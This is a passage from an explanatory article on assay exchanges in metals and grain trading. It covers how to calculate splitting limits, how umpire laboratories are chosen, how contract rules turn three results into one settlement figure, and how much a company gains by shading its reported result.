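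The buyer rejected the cargo. Gafta's Appeal Board, which hears appeals from the association's arbitrators, awarded the buyer $360,374.52 and £13,071.92 in damages, according to Lloyd's Law Reporter. The seller then asked the High Court whether its certificate had been final. Three years after signing the contract in July 2008, the companies were still in dispute over a clause intended to avoid this. A contract that provides for a second analysis should also specify what happens when the second result contradicts the first. Assay exchange contracts do this with a splitting limit and an umpire.

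A government can also issue the final certificate, and under Gafta's rules it then draws the samples alone. The buyer can still have the grain tested on arrival, but on a different sample, possibly taken after weeks at sea. If the results differ, the grain may have changed during the voyage, and the buyer may have no sealed part of the original sample to test.

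## How wide a splitting limit should be

The copper contracts described above let two results differ by anything from 0.20 to 0.5 percentage points before an umpire has to test the sealed part. If the limit is too narrow, the companies pay an umpire to settle differences that two good laboratories would produce anyway. If it is too wide, they average two results even when one is plainly wrong. To choose a limit, they need to know how much two careful laboratories' results usually differ when they test the same powder.

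Suppose both laboratories are honest and unbiased, and results from different laboratories have a standard deviation of s. The difference between two results varies more than either result does, because it contains both errors. As in the platinum example, the variances add up:

variance of the difference = s² + s² = 2s²

standard deviation of the difference = √2 × s

The exact range for 95% of a bell curve is 1.96 standard deviations either side of the average, so honest laboratories will exceed the following limit only one time in twenty:

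splitting limit = 1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.77s

One in twenty is a convention. Companies that wanted only one false alarm in a hundred would use 3.64s.

### Limits for copper, gold and silver

The Australian company OREAS sells powders of known composition, which laboratories use to check their work. One of them, OREAS 994, is a copper concentrate with a certified content of 30.00% copper and a standard deviation of 0.086 points among umpire laboratories. For this material:

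splitting limit = 1.96 × √2 × 0.086 ≈ 0.24 percentage points

With the same standard deviation, about 10% of honest pairs would differ by more than 0.20 points, 1.4% by more than 0.30, and only about one in 25,000 by more than 0.50. Solaris's copper limit of 0.20 would send seven times as many lots to an umpire as Freeport-McMoRan's limit of 0.3. A cargo of twenty lots would have two disputes on average under Solaris's limit, and either could delay the final figure for the whole cargo.

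The 0.086 is probably a low estimate for ordinary trade, because umpire laboratories specialise in this work and, as Esbensen and Vogel pointed out, the powder in laboratory comparisons is often finer than a commercial sample. If the figure describes laboratory averages rather than single tests, single tests would vary more.

Two Canadian reference concentrates give wider limits. Natural Resources Canada's *Certified Reference Material* (2011) is the certificate for a concentrate with 23.985% copper. It gives a standard deviation of 0.039 points within a laboratory and a separate one of 0.098 between laboratories. A single result from a laboratory picked at random contains both errors:

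s = √(0.039² + 0.098²) ≈ 0.105

The limit is then 0.29 points. For an older concentrate with 25.62% copper, Natural Resources Canada's *Certified Reference Material* (2000) gives 0.07 and 0.12, which lead to a limit of 0.39. For these three materials, a copper limit from 0.24 to 0.39 would be reasonable. Solaris's limit of 0.20 looks tight, and the 0.5 in Gold Resource's contract looks loose.

The 2011 certificate also covers gold and silver, so the same calculation can test the other limits in the three contracts. The last three columns show how often two honest laboratories would need an umpire if each reported a single test.

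| Metal and content | s | One-in-twenty limit | Solaris | Freeport-McMoRan | Gold Resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, 23.985% | 0.105 points | 0.29 points | 18% | 4% | 0.1% |
| Gold, 14.01 grams per tonne | 0.48 grams | 1.33 grams | 88% | 46% | 3% |
| Silver, 120.7 grams per tonne | 4.4 grams | 12.2 grams | 42% | 2% | Almost never |

Solaris allows a difference of 0.1 grams of gold per tonne, which two good laboratories would exceed on nearly every lot of this material. Solaris's own concentrate may contain much less gold, and the error is normally smaller at lower grades. But even on the older Canadian concentrate, with 4.94 grams per tonne, about 85% of pairs of results would differ by more than 0.1 grams. Unless Solaris's concentrate contains very little gold, most lots would go to the umpire.

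A limit also has to suit the method of analysis. The 2011 certificate has a second entry for copper, under a different footnote, with almost the same average but standard deviations of 0.29 within laboratories and 0.60 between them. The second group of laboratories probably used a less precise method. The one-in-twenty limit for their results would be about 1.85 points, six times as wide, on the same powder.

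### The same two laboratories every time

"One time in twenty" applies to two laboratories picked at random, but a mine and a smelter with a long contract use the same two laboratories for every lot. Lasting differences between laboratories account for 86% of the variance in the Canadian copper figures.

If two laboratories have the same small bias, their results differ only through the within-laboratory standard deviation of 0.039, and the difference will exceed 0.20 points about three times in 10,000. But biases 0.20 points apart are not unusual when the between-laboratory standard deviation is 0.098, and two such laboratories will exceed a limit of 0.20 on half of all lots. A limit of 0.30 would reduce this to about 3.5% without removing the difference in bias.

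A company cannot judge its splitting limit from the number of disputes alone. A contract may produce no disputes because both laboratories are excellent, or because the limit is so wide that nobody notices a poor laboratory's errors.

### When each laboratory averages several tests

Laboratories often test a sample several times and report the average. In 2015, Forrest, Hinds and Theron presented a formula for this case at an LBMA conference, after customers and others had asked for tighter splitting limits. They wanted a statistical check on whether a proposed limit was reasonable. Murray, in *Deleterious Metals & Their Impact on Splitting Limits & Assay Exchanges*, explains how they rearranged Student's t-test, a standard test of whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain:

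splitting limit = t × S × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tests at the two laboratories, and S is the standard deviation of a single test, which the formula assumes is the same at both. The multiplier t, which comes from a table, is close to 1.96 if S is estimated from hundreds of tests, but 2.45 if S is estimated from only four tests at each laboratory, because the estimate is then less certain.

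The square root follows from the variances. An average of n tests has a variance of S²/n, so the difference between two averages has a variance of S²/n₁ + S²/n₂. With one test at each laboratory and a reliable estimate of S, the formula gives 2.77S, as before. With four tests at each, it gives half that.

That looks like a cheap way to tighten a limit, but repeat tests leave each laboratory's bias in its average. If b is the standard deviation between laboratories and w the one within them, the limit should be:

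splitting limit = 1.96 × √[2b² + w²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

For the 2011 Canadian copper figures, running four tests at each laboratory instead of one narrows the limit only from 0.29 to 0.28. Calculating S from one laboratory's repeat tests leaves out b and gives a limit of 0.054, which about 70% of honest pairs would exceed.

### Two mines and one limit

Murray tried the 2015 formula on data from his employer, Asahi Refining. The data came from two mines' doré, the impure gold and silver alloy that mines send to refiners. The mines had the same owner, and the doré from both was roughly 80% gold. One mine's doré also contained a good deal of arsenic and lead, but the contract limit for gold was 0.10% for both, or about 2.5 troy ounces.

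| | High arsenic and lead | Low arsenic and lead |
|---|---|---|
| Arsenic | 3% | Trace |
| Lead | 0.65% | 0.08% |
| Lots for which Asahi ran repeats or extra samples | 80% | None |
| Lots sent to umpire under the 0.10% limit | 27% | 5% |
| Limit from the 2015 formula | 0.32% | 0.064% |
| Lots sent to umpire under the formula's limit | 8% | 12% |
| Umpire cases that Asahi won | 80% | 86% |

Asahi ran four repeat tests on each lot, and the results varied seven times as much, on average, for the doré with more arsenic and lead. Murray's measurements cover 75 separate melts. The laboratory tried to compensate by testing more often, and sometimes used up nearly the whole sample.

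Impurities can make molten metal separate, so two samples from the same lot may really differ. In an earlier talk, Murray had shown this for iron, which does not mix with silver, and nickel, which mixes with it only in small proportions. The scatter grew with the amount of nickel, but with arsenic it stopped depending on the amount above about 1%, up to at least 7%. A contract could have one limit for doré below about 1% arsenic and a wider one above that, but a limit that rose steadily with the arsenic content would not match these data.

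By the formula's standard, a single limit of 0.10% was too narrow for the high-arsenic doré, at less than a third of the calculated limit, and too wide for the other mine's doré, at more than 1.5 times the calculated limit. Using the formula brought the two dispute rates much closer together, but both stayed above the 5% it should produce.

Murray explains that the formula assumes both laboratories use the same technique, run the same number of tests and have no bias, which he calls unrealistic. Asahi was running extra tests on 80% of the high-arsenic lots, and he did not expect the customer or the umpire to do the same. S also appears to come from Asahi's own repeat tests, so it would leave out lasting differences between laboratories.

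The errors also do not seem to follow a bell curve. If they did, laboratories that differed by more than 0.10% on 27% of lots would differ by more than 0.32% on fewer than one lot in a thousand, but Murray's figure is 8%. A constant bias at one laboratory could not explain a gap that large. More likely, the laboratories agree fairly well on most lots and disagree badly on a few, because some lots are much more uneven than others or because somebody made a mistake. A formula based on the bell curve will underestimate how often these large disagreements occur.

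Murray does not define a win, but he presumably means that Asahi's result was closer to the umpire's than the mine's was. Equally good laboratories would each win about half the time. He concludes that the refiner's laboratory has an advantage because it usually has more money, more specialised staff and a longer record with the method. That is plausible, but the umpire may also share some of the refiner's habits and errors, and a result can be closer to the umpire's without being closer to the true value. At a dispute rate of 5%, even 140 lots would produce only seven disputes, so the percentages may also rest on few cases. LBMA (2015) notes that the talks in its conference proceedings are not peer reviewed.

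### A wide gap need not mean a worse average

Suppose a buyer and seller find 27.80% and 28.20% copper. If both laboratories are unbiased and their errors are independent, equally large on average and distributed in a bell curve, the average of 28.00% is no less reliable than the same average from 27.99% and 28.01%, even though the first two results are further apart.

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. For the average of the two results and the difference between them, it is:

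covariance = ½ × (variance of seller's error − variance of buyer's error)

When the two variances are equal, the covariance is zero, so for bell-curve errors the size of the gap is unrelated to the error of the average. If the results are 0.40 points apart, the seller may be 0.40 too high and the buyer right, which makes the average 0.20 too high, but it is just as likely that the seller is right and the buyer is 0.40 too low, which makes the average 0.20 too low. With the OREAS standard deviation of 0.086, the average has a standard deviation of 0.061 whether the results are 0.01 or 0.40 points apart. A third test would make the settlement more accurate, but it would help just as much on a lot where the two results agreed.

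A wide gap is a reason to send a lot to an umpire because it makes problems other than ordinary random error more likely. If random error were the only problem, there would be no reason to choose those lots over any others. Two honest laboratories with this standard deviation would differ by at least 0.40 points only about once in a thousand pairs, so anyone who sees such a gap should suspect a mistake.

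Suppose one laboratory result in a hundred contains a blunder of a full percentage point, perhaps because somebody swapped two bottles. About 200 of every 10,000 pairs would then contain a blunder, and in almost all of these the two results would differ by more than any of the limits below.

| Splitting limit | Disputes with a blunder | Disputes from ordinary error | Share with a blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
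| 0.20 points | 200 | 980 | 17% |
| 0.30 points | 200 | 134 | 60% |

The narrower limit makes the companies pay for about 850 more umpire tests and catches no more of these blunders. It would catch more small ones, such as errors of 0.25 points, but these cost less. If the companies averaged two assays and one was wrong by one point, the settlement on a 500-tonne lot would be wrong by 2.5 tonnes of copper, worth about $30,000.

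The gap between the two results also matters when one laboratory is less precise than the other. Suppose the buyer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 points and the seller's 0.15. If the seller's result is 0.30 points higher, most of that gap is probably the seller's error. The best estimate would give the buyer's result 90% of the weight, so the simple average is likely to be about 0.12 points too high. Sellers are unlikely to sign a contract with that weighting, but an umpire's result can correct part of the error in the average.

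The gap on a single lot is much less useful for finding bias. If one laboratory reads 0.10 points higher than the other on average, a limit of 0.30 will send about 5% of lots to the umpire instead of 1.4%. The other 95% settle on the average of the two results, which includes half the bias, and the companies can find the bias only by comparing their results over many lots.

### Published rules for oil and metals

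The International Organization for Standardization lists 55 standards from its technical committee for copper, lead, zinc and nickel concentrates, on sampling, chemical analysis and physical testing. None appears to set a splitting limit, but several would help companies calculate one.

ISO's *Copper sulfide concentrates* (2018) covers two ways of measuring copper contents from 15% to 50% by iodine titration. The longer method first separates the copper from other elements that could interfere. The standard has a clause on precision between laboratories, which a splitting limit depends on. ISO's *Copper, lead, zinc and nickel concentrates* (2025) explains how companies can measure the standard deviations of their own sampling, sample preparation and analysis. ISO 13292 has methods for finding bias in sampling, which companies can also use to check whether results from exchanged samples differ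 significantly.

Other trades have turned the standard deviation into a ready-made limit. *Collaborative Study*, from the International Organisation of Vine and Wine (OIV), defines a method's reproducibility as a number, R. Two single results from different laboratories on identical material should differ by less than R with a stated probability. At the usual 95%, R is the 2.77s calculated above. ISO 5725-6 (ISO, 1994) is a general standard for calculating such limits and checking whether results are acceptable. Its reasoning is that a difference within a test's normal variation does not show that two batches really differ. ISO 4259 covers the use of R for petroleum.

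The oil trade also has a procedure for disputes, D3244, from the American standards organisation ASTM International. Fuel contracts often set a maximum or minimum for some property, and a supplier may ship a fuel that passed one test but then fails the customer's. Alex Lau, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the procedure, described it in ASTM Standardization News (2012). If the two results differ by no more than R, the companies average them. If the results differ by more, the companies reject both and test again, using material that both have agreed on.

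This is the splitting limit in another form, with two important differences. The companies take R from the published test method instead of negotiating it. And when the gap is too wide, the laboratories discard both results and start again, so a blunder does not remain as one of three results. However, honest laboratories will also discard two good results about one time in twenty.

The companies then compare the average with an acceptance limit, which may be stricter or looser than the contract limit. Suppose a fuel may contain at most 10 parts per million of sulphur, R is 2, and the two results are 9.0 and 10.6. They differ by 1.6, so the companies average them and get 9.8. If the errors follow a bell curve, that average has a standard deviation of R/3.92, or about 0.51.

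| How important the specification is | Chance of accepting fuel with exactly 10 parts per million | Acceptance limit | Is 9.8 accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 5% | 9.16 | No |
| Risk shared equally | 50% | 10.00 | Yes |
| Not critical | 95% | 10.84 | Yes |

For a critical specification, the customer needs to be highly confident that the fuel meets the limit, so the supplier bears most of the risk of measurement error. The 5% and 95% are the defaults Lau described, but the companies can agree on other figures. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Utilization of Test Data to Determine Conformance with Specifications* (2024) requires them to do so before testing begins, when neither knows which choice would help it.

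ASTM International also sets conditions that a typical splitting limit lacks. A laboratory must have records showing that its everyday precision is good enough. It must also test a reference material to within 0.7R of the accepted value, which is about two standard deviations, or do comparably well in an agreed comparison between laboratories. These checks address the assumptions of equal precision and no bias, which Murray found unrealistic in the gold trade, but a laboratory could still read consistently high by up to 0.7R and pass.

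### What is left to negotiate

The metal price is a poor reason to change a splitting limit, though Murray suspects that some companies base their limits on a sense that higher prices mean more risk. Suppose copper doubles in price, and the companies halve their limit from 0.30 to 0.15 points so that the largest difference they average is worth the same as before. Their laboratories would be no more precise, so with the OREAS standard deviation, the share of honest pairs that need an umpire would rise from 1.4% to about 22%. The umpire's test also has errors.

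Murray uses the 2015 formula as a check when somebody proposes a limit that seems wrong for the material, or when he has little data of his own. This seems the right role for it, because the companies can measure s but still have to decide how many false alarms to accept. That decision can reasonably depend on the cost of an umpire and the value of a lot. A 3.64s limit would make sense for cheap material if an umpire's fee exceeded what most disputes were worth.

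Companies that want a narrower limit should first try to bring their laboratories' results closer together. For copper, the Canadian figures suggest that more repeat tests would achieve little. If using the same method and calibrating against the same reference powder halved the standard deviation between laboratories from 0.098 to 0.049, the companies could reduce the limit from 0.29 to 0.17 points without causing more false alarms. They would need to be confident in the powder's certified value, though, because an error in it would shift both laboratories' results in the same direction and leave no gap between them.

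## How the umpire is chosen and how its result fixes the final figure

Before a sealed part goes to an umpire, the companies need to know which laboratory will test it and how its result will affect the price. For example, the buyer of a 500-tonne lot might find 27.80% copper and the seller 28.30%. If the umpire finds 28.00%, one common rule sets the settlement value at 28.00%, while another sets it at 27.90%. The difference is half a tonne of copper, worth about $6,100.

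### Agreeing on a laboratory

Metal traders often list acceptable umpires in the contract, before any dispute arises. The *Copper Concentrates Sales Agreement* (Law Insider, 2016) between Thompson Creek and the trading company Louis Dreyfus has such a list in an appendix. When the copper, gold or silver results for a lot are too far apart, the seller or its representative sends a reserve sample by air freight to one of the listed umpires, which reports its result to both companies. The companies have 135 days from the date of the bill of lading (the carrier's receipt for the cargo) to finish all assays, including any by an umpire.

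If a contract lists several umpires, the companies still have to choose one for each dispute. Suppose that one umpire usually reads 0.10 percentage points high and another 0.10 low. Companies that have traded with each other for years may have noticed, so the seller will ask for the first and the buyer for the second. Some precious-metals contracts avoid this argument by making the listed umpires take turns, lot by lot. Law Insider's *Rotation Among Umpires Sample Clauses* has several examples, with lists of three or four laboratories. Over thirty disputes, three umpires would test ten lots each, and their biases would partly cancel. Rotation can't cancel the bias in a single dispute, but it still prevents either company from picking the umpire after seeing the results.

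Other companies choose the umpire together once they have a dispute. Umicore's *Guidelines for Resolving Refining Settlement Discrepancies* (2024) name three approved laboratories, and the refiner and its customer must agree on one of them. The guidelines have no procedure for cases where the two cannot agree, and the guidelines are not binding until both have accepted them in writing.

A company that likes the current figure could exploit this by rejecting every laboratory proposed. In the grain and feed trade, if buyer and seller cannot agree on a laboratory for a third analysis, either can ask Gafta to appoint one from its approved register, so the other can delay the appointment a little but not prevent it. The applicant must provide evidence of the contract and a copy of the notice telling the other party about the application, and Gafta charges each party £150.

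### Accreditation and ring tests

The usual formal qualification for an umpire laboratory is accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. An outside body checks the laboratory's methods, equipment, staff and records. This makes careless work less likely, but it doesn't show how closely the laboratory's results match those of other laboratories. To measure that, laboratories test the same material and compare results, in what the trade calls ring tests or proficiency tests.

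Gafta (2026) requires the laboratories on its register to take part in two rounds a year, under rules that took effect in August. A laboratory approved for grain must report moisture and protein, and one approved for feed must report ash, fibre, moisture, oil and protein. Each result receives a z-score:

z = (laboratory's result − reference value) / target standard deviation

The reference value normally comes from the participants' own results. The target standard deviation is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. If the reference value for protein is 12.00% and the target standard deviation is 0.20 points, a laboratory that reports 12.44% has a z-score of 2.2. Gafta fails any result with a z-score of 2 or more in either direction. A laboratory that fails once stays on the register with a warning. If it fails the same test in the next round, Gafta suspends it.

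The second chance is sensible. A good laboratory whose z-scores follow the standard bell curve will fail any single test about 4.6% of the time. With five tests, it will fail at least one in about 21% of rounds if the errors are independent, but it has only a 1% chance of failing the same test in two given consecutive rounds.

But the test also allows some bias. A laboratory that always reads one target standard deviation too high, with little scatter, will have a z-score near 1 and pass every round. In a copper ring test with a target standard deviation of 0.10 points, it could add 0.10 points to every result and keep its approval. Because the scheme compares laboratories with one another, an error that most of them share will shift the reference value and go unnoticed.

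Gafta keeps individual scores confidential. A trader can see whether a laboratory is on the register, but not whether it passed with a z-score of 0.1 or 1.9. Mycotoxin tests are voluntary and do not lead to approval, even though whether a buyer accepts a cargo can depend on a contract limit on mycotoxins.

Results for precious metals show how much a laboratory's performance can depend on the material. *Proficiency Testing* (Harby, 2019) gives figures for the LBMA's gold tests from 2012 to 2019, which had 40 to 63 laboratories a year. In six of the eight years, 85% to 96% of laboratories had z-scores within ±2, and 2% to 4% were beyond ±3. In 2017, only 58% were within ±2, and 28% were beyond ±3. That is about 17 of 60 laboratories, where a bell curve would predict none. The 2017 sample contained more silver, and more of the minor metals that Harby grouped as "other", than any other year's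 sample, which may have made it harder to test. In the first two silver tests, 18% and 10% of laboratories were beyond ±3.

Most of these laboratories were probably not umpires, since the participants included refiners, assay offices and government laboratories. Even so, companies choosing an umpire should ask for its recent scores on similar material. None of the metal clauses above requires this.

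### Umpires that also work for buyers and sellers

The same few firms appear on many umpire lists. Umicore's approved umpires are Alfred H. Knight, Bureau Veritas and Ledoux. One of the rotation clauses names Ledoux, Inspectorate and a company in St Helens, England, that is almost certainly Alfred H. Knight. Bureau Veritas bought Inspectorate in 2010, so the two lists cover the same three groups.

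These firms also do what the trade calls party analysis, in which a mine or trader without its own laboratory can hire one of them to produce its side of the assay exchange. SGS's *Party/Umpire Analysis* (2013) advertises both services from the same three laboratories, in the Netherlands, Canada and Peru. According to the leaflet, the Canadian laboratory has tested metals for over 20 years and built "strong, long-term laboratory-client relationships". A laboratory could therefore work for a mine in one sale and be the umpire in the mine's next dispute.

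Thompson Creek's contract prevents the most obvious conflict of interest by stating that neither company's assayer may be one of the umpires "at that time". The clause would not exclude a laboratory that worked for the seller last year or hopes to next year. It also doesn't mention other laboratories in the same group, so one might work for the buyer while another was the umpire.

An umpire has a commercial reason to be fair, because buyers and sellers have to accept it. Smelters would soon stop listing a laboratory known to favour mines. But a small bias towards a regular client would be hard to notice, especially when the companies have few disputes. A simple precaution would be to send the umpire a numbered sample without the two results or the companies' names. Neither Umicore nor Thompson Creek's contract requires this.

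Even fair-minded laboratories can have a conflict if they use the same methods. SGS's three laboratories use uniform methods, which is normally an advantage, but if one tests the seller's part of the sample and another is the umpire, they may agree because they make the same mistake.

### From three results to one

Umicore averages the two results if they differ by no more than 0.3 percentage points by weight. If an umpire has to test the sample, the settlement value is the middle of the three results, whether or not it is the umpire's, which amounts to the middle-result rule.

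For the lot at the start of this section, an umpire result of 28.45% gives a settlement value of 28.30%, the seller's figure. An umpire result of 28.00% gives 28.00%. The settlement value never falls outside the range between the two companies' results, whatever the umpire's result.

Gafta uses the nearest-pair rule for animal feed, biomass, marine and animal products and malting barley, where the contract adjusts the price for quality. One laboratory tests the goods first. Either party then has 14 days from receiving the certificate to request a second analysis by a different laboratory. If the two results differ by no more than 0.50%, their average is final. Otherwise, either party can request a third analysis, and the settlement value is the average of the two closest results. If the three results are equally spaced, the settlement value is the average of all three.

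The same 0.50% limit applies to every constituent, but it is unlikely to suit all of them, because laboratories do not measure protein, oil and fibre with the same precision. A difference of exactly 0.50 points is within the limit, so if Gafta's rule applied to the copper results in the example, the companies would average them and settle on 28.05%. For the results to go to an umpire, the example needs a narrower limit, such as the 0.30 points common in the copper trade.

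With that limit, an umpire result of 28.45% gives a settlement value of 28.375%, the average of that result and the seller's 28.30%. Those two are the nearest pair, at 0.15 points apart, while the two companies' results are 0.50 apart. The buyer therefore pays for more copper than the seller found. If the umpire's result is 28.00%, it is closest to the buyer's 27.80%, so the settlement value is 27.90%.

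The third possibility is to use the umpire's result alone, as American smelters did in the early twentieth century. Gafta has a similar rule for fertiliser. The buyer arranges the first analysis with an independent laboratory of its choice, and the seller has 14 days after receiving the certificate to request a second analysis. If the seller does so, any price allowance depends only on the second result. There is no splitting limit, and the buyer has no equivalent right. In the copper example, the final figure would be 28.45% or 28.00% if the umpire's result alone were used.

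Thompson Creek's contract combines two of these rules. If the umpire's result falls between the two companies' results, the settlement value is the average of the umpire's result and the nearer company's. If it falls outside that range, the settlement value is the middle of the three results.

| Rule | Umpire finds 28.45% | Umpire finds 28.00% |
|---|---|---|
| Middle result | 28.30% | 28.00% |
| Nearest pair | 28.375% | 27.90% |
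| Umpire final | 28.45% | 28.00% |
| Thompson Creek | 28.30% | 27.90% |

When the umpire's result is close to the midpoint between the other two, a tiny difference in that result can change the settlement value a lot under both the nearest-pair rule and the Thompson Creek variant. The midpoint here is 28.05%. If the umpire finds 28.04%, the buyer's result is nearer and the settlement value is 27.92%. If the umpire finds 28.06%, the seller's is nearer and the settlement value is 28.18%. The 0.02-point difference between these umpire results is less than the usual scatter when one laboratory repeats a test, but it changes the settlement value by 0.26 points. On this lot, that is 1.3 tonnes of copper, worth about $15,800. Under the middle-result rule or an umpire-final clause, the settlement value would change by only 0.02 points.

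If the umpire finds exactly 28.05%, Gafta's provision for equally spaced results makes that the final figure. Thompson Creek's contract divides the umpire's fee in that case but doesn't expressly set the price. The sensible reading is that the companies use the middle result, but a company that stood to gain 0.125 points could argue otherwise.

### Which rule is most accurate?

Suppose all three laboratories are unbiased and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s. If all three tested every lot, the standard deviation would be 0.71s for the average of the buyer's and seller's results, 0.67s for the middle of the three results, and 0.58s for the average of all three.

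For the nearest pair, the mathematics goes back at least to Lieblein (1952), in *Properties of certain statistics involving closest pair in sample of 3 observations*, a research paper from the US National Bureau of Standards. The standard deviation follows from comparing the nearest pair with the average of all three results, which has a variance of s²/3. The nearest-pair rule drops the result furthest from that average. This moves the figure in the other direction, by half the dropped result's distance from the average. For a bell curve, the square of that distance averages (2/3 + √3/π)s², or about 1.218s². The movement is independent of the error in the average of all three, so the variances add up:

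variance = s²/3 + 1.218s²/4 ≈ 0.638s²

standard deviation ≈ 0.80s

So the average of the nearest pair is less precise than the average of two results chosen without looking at them. The third test makes the figure worse because the rule uses it to decide which result to discard, and with ordinary random error the discarded result is as good as the others.

But companies send a lot to an umpire only when the gap between their results is large, which changes the comparison. The next table therefore also covers two kinds of disputed lot. In one, ordinary error alone has put the buyer's and seller's results 3s apart, slightly more than the one-in-twenty limit of 2.77s. In the other, one company's laboratory has made a very large mistake, such as testing the wrong bottle. The figures are typical errors, calculated as the square root of the average squared error.

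| Settlement value | All lots | Results 3s apart, ordinary error | One company's result badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of buyer and seller | 0.71s | 0.71s | About half the mistake |
| Umpire's result | 1.00s | 1.00s | 1.00s |
| Middle result | 0.67s | 0.83s | 1.00s |
| Nearest pair | 0.80s | 1.09s | 0.71s |
| Thompson Creek | 0.72s | 1.03s | 0.87s |
| Average of all three | 0.58s | 0.58s | About a third of the mistake |

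When the only problem is ordinary error, all four rules for using the umpire's result are less accurate than averaging the first two results without calling an umpire. The nearest-pair rule is also less accurate than using the umpire's result alone. When two honest laboratories are 3s apart, the true value is most likely near their midpoint, and each laboratory is probably wrong by about 1.5s. Averaging the umpire's result with either of them brings part of that error into the settlement.

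If one result is badly wrong, the nearest-pair rule works best because it discards that result and averages the two good ones. The middle-result rule also avoids the mistake, but it always picks whichever good result is closer to the bad one. Averaging all three would work poorly, because a mistake of one percentage point would still move the settlement value by about a third of a point.

The best rule therefore depends on why lots reach the umpire, which depends on the splitting limit. In the previous section's example, one result in a hundred was wrong by a full point, and s was 0.086. With a limit of 0.20 points, only 17% of disputes would involve such a mistake, and the typical error over all disputed lots would be about 0.86s under the middle-result rule and 1.02s under the nearest-pair rule. With a limit of 0.30, 60% of disputes would involve a mistake, and the two rules would be about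 equally accurate. With the 0.5-point limit in Gold Resource's contract, nearly all disputes would involve a mistake, and the nearest pair would be clearly better. So a company with a narrow limit should prefer the middle result, and one with a wide limit has a good case for using the nearest pair.

### Two matching results can both be wrong

Two of three honest results will often seem to confirm each other by chance, because three random numbers are rarely evenly spaced. The nearest-pair rule appeals to common sense because most people who see results of 28.00%, 28.02% and 28.12% will suspect the third. In that example, the larger gap between neighbouring results is five times the smaller. If errors follow a bell curve, the larger gap will be at least five times the smaller about 30% of the time, and at least ten times the smaller about 16% of the time.

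The effect is stronger when the first two results are already far apart. *On the Conditional Distribution of the Mean of the Two Closest*, by Visagie and Lombard, studies a procedure for coal in which a laboratory makes a third measurement if the first two disagree, and averages it with the nearer of them. If the errors follow a bell curve, the distribution of the final figure has two peaks, one on each side of the true value, so the figure is more likely to be moderately too high or too low than to be right. In the copper example, if the lot really contains 28.05%, the umpire will probably find something close to that, but the rule then averages it with either 27.80% or 28.30%, which moves the final figure away from the true value.

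Visagie and Lombard also tried the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than the bell curve and produces very large errors more often. With these errors, the distribution of the final figure had a single peak at the true value. They then compared both distributions with the differences between paired ash measurements on 199 batches of coal. The Laplace distribution fitted somewhat better, but the test did not clearly reject either, and they drew no firm conclusion because batches of coal vary so much. Murray's gold data in the previous section also contained too many large differences for a bell curve. If this pattern is common, the nearest-pair rule works better in practice than the bell-curve figures suggest.

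Agreement is most misleading when two laboratories share a bias. Suppose the lot contains 28.30% copper, as the seller found, but the buyer's laboratory and the umpire both use a method that leaves some copper undissolved. The buyer finds 27.80% and the umpire 27.85%. The settlement value is 27.85% under the middle-result rule and 27.825% under the nearest-pair rule. The seller loses between $27,000 and $29,000, and the two matching results make its laboratory appear to be at fault.

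The refiner's high win rate in Murray's data could have the same cause. To find out, the companies could have all the laboratories test a reference powder whose composition was established by several independent methods.

### Errors the umpire cannot correct

An umpire cannot correct a faulty primary sample, because it tests part of that same sample, and it cannot correct a method error that all three laboratories share. Thompson Creek's contract, like Solaris's, requires the umpire to use fire assay for gold and silver, with the same corrections for lost metal as the companies' own laboratories. This makes the results comparable, which they must be for the companies to average any of them. But if the standard correction is too small for the concentrate being tested, all three results will be too low. An umpire that used a different method might reveal the error, but the companies would then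 have to decide which method to believe.

The umpire can also make a mistake, and the rules differ greatly in how much that mistake changes the settlement value. Suppose the umpire should have found 28.00% but mixes up two bottles and reports 29.00%. Under an umpire-final clause, the settlement value is 29.00%, and the buyer pays almost $61,000 for about 5 tonnes of copper that do not exist. The middle-result rule and Thompson Creek's contract both limit the settlement value to 28.30%. Under Gafta's nearest-pair rule, the buyer's and seller's results are now the closest two, so the settlement value is their average, 28.05%, which the splitting limit had ruled out.

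A smaller mistake can do more harm under the nearest-pair rule, because it is harder to spot. If the umpire reports 28.50% instead of 28.00%, the umpire's and seller's results become the nearest pair, and the settlement value is 28.40%. The middle-result rule still gives 28.30%.

A fourth test could catch some of these mistakes, and Thompson Creek's contract provides material for one. The companies divide each lot's sample into nine parts and set aside three for the umpire and reserve. But the contract makes the figure calculated from the umpire's result final and binding, and its assay provisions do not let either company ask for another test.

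## Who gains from shading a result, and who pays the umpire

A company shades a result when it reports a figure slightly more favourable to itself than the one its laboratory found. Suppose the laboratories of a mine and a smelter both find 28.00% copper in a lot, but the mine reports 28.10%. The gap is within their splitting limit of 0.30 points, so they settle on the average, 28.05%. Every 0.10 points the mine adds to its result raises the average by 0.05 points, as long as the gap stays within the limit. The smelter, as the buyer, gains in the same way by subtracting from its result.

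Companies are supposed to report what their laboratories found, but Esbensen and Vogel acknowledge that companies can submit any figure they like. *The Elephant in the Room*, a later version of their article, adds that Switzerland requires companies to provide the exact result, while most countries do not.

Once the gap exceeds the limit, exaggeration earns much less. If the mine reports 28.40%, the smelter 28.00% and the umpire 28.02%, the middle-result rule gives 28.02%. The mine would have got the same by reporting 28.60%, because when the seller's figure is the highest of the three, the settlement value is the higher of the other two. Under the nearest-pair rule, the companies discard the mine's figure and settle on 28.01%.

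### Adding 0.15 points to every result

A mine that wants to shade its results has to guess how much it can add without sending the lot to the umpire. Suppose both laboratories are unbiased and each laboratory's results have a standard deviation of 0.086 points, as for the OREAS powder. The difference between their results then has a standard deviation of 0.122 points, and about 1.4% of lots go to the umpire if the splitting limit is 0.30 points.

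If the mine adds 0.15 points to every result, the difference is 0.15 on average. It exceeds the limit when ordinary error adds another 0.15:

(0.30 − 0.15) / 0.122 ≈ 1.23 standard deviations

About 11% of a bell curve's area lies beyond that point, so roughly one lot in nine goes to the umpire. On the others, the mine gains 0.075 percentage points on average. If no lot in a cargo of 10,000 dry tonnes needed an umpire, the gain would be 7.5 tonnes of copper, worth about $91,000.

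On disputed lots, the mine gains only about 0.01 points on average under the middle-result rule and loses about 0.01 under the nearest-pair rule. The table combines disputed and undisputed lots and leaves out the umpire's fee.

| Points added to each result | Lots sent to umpire | Tonnes of copper gained, middle-result rule | Tonnes of copper gained, nearest-pair rule |
|---|---|---|---|
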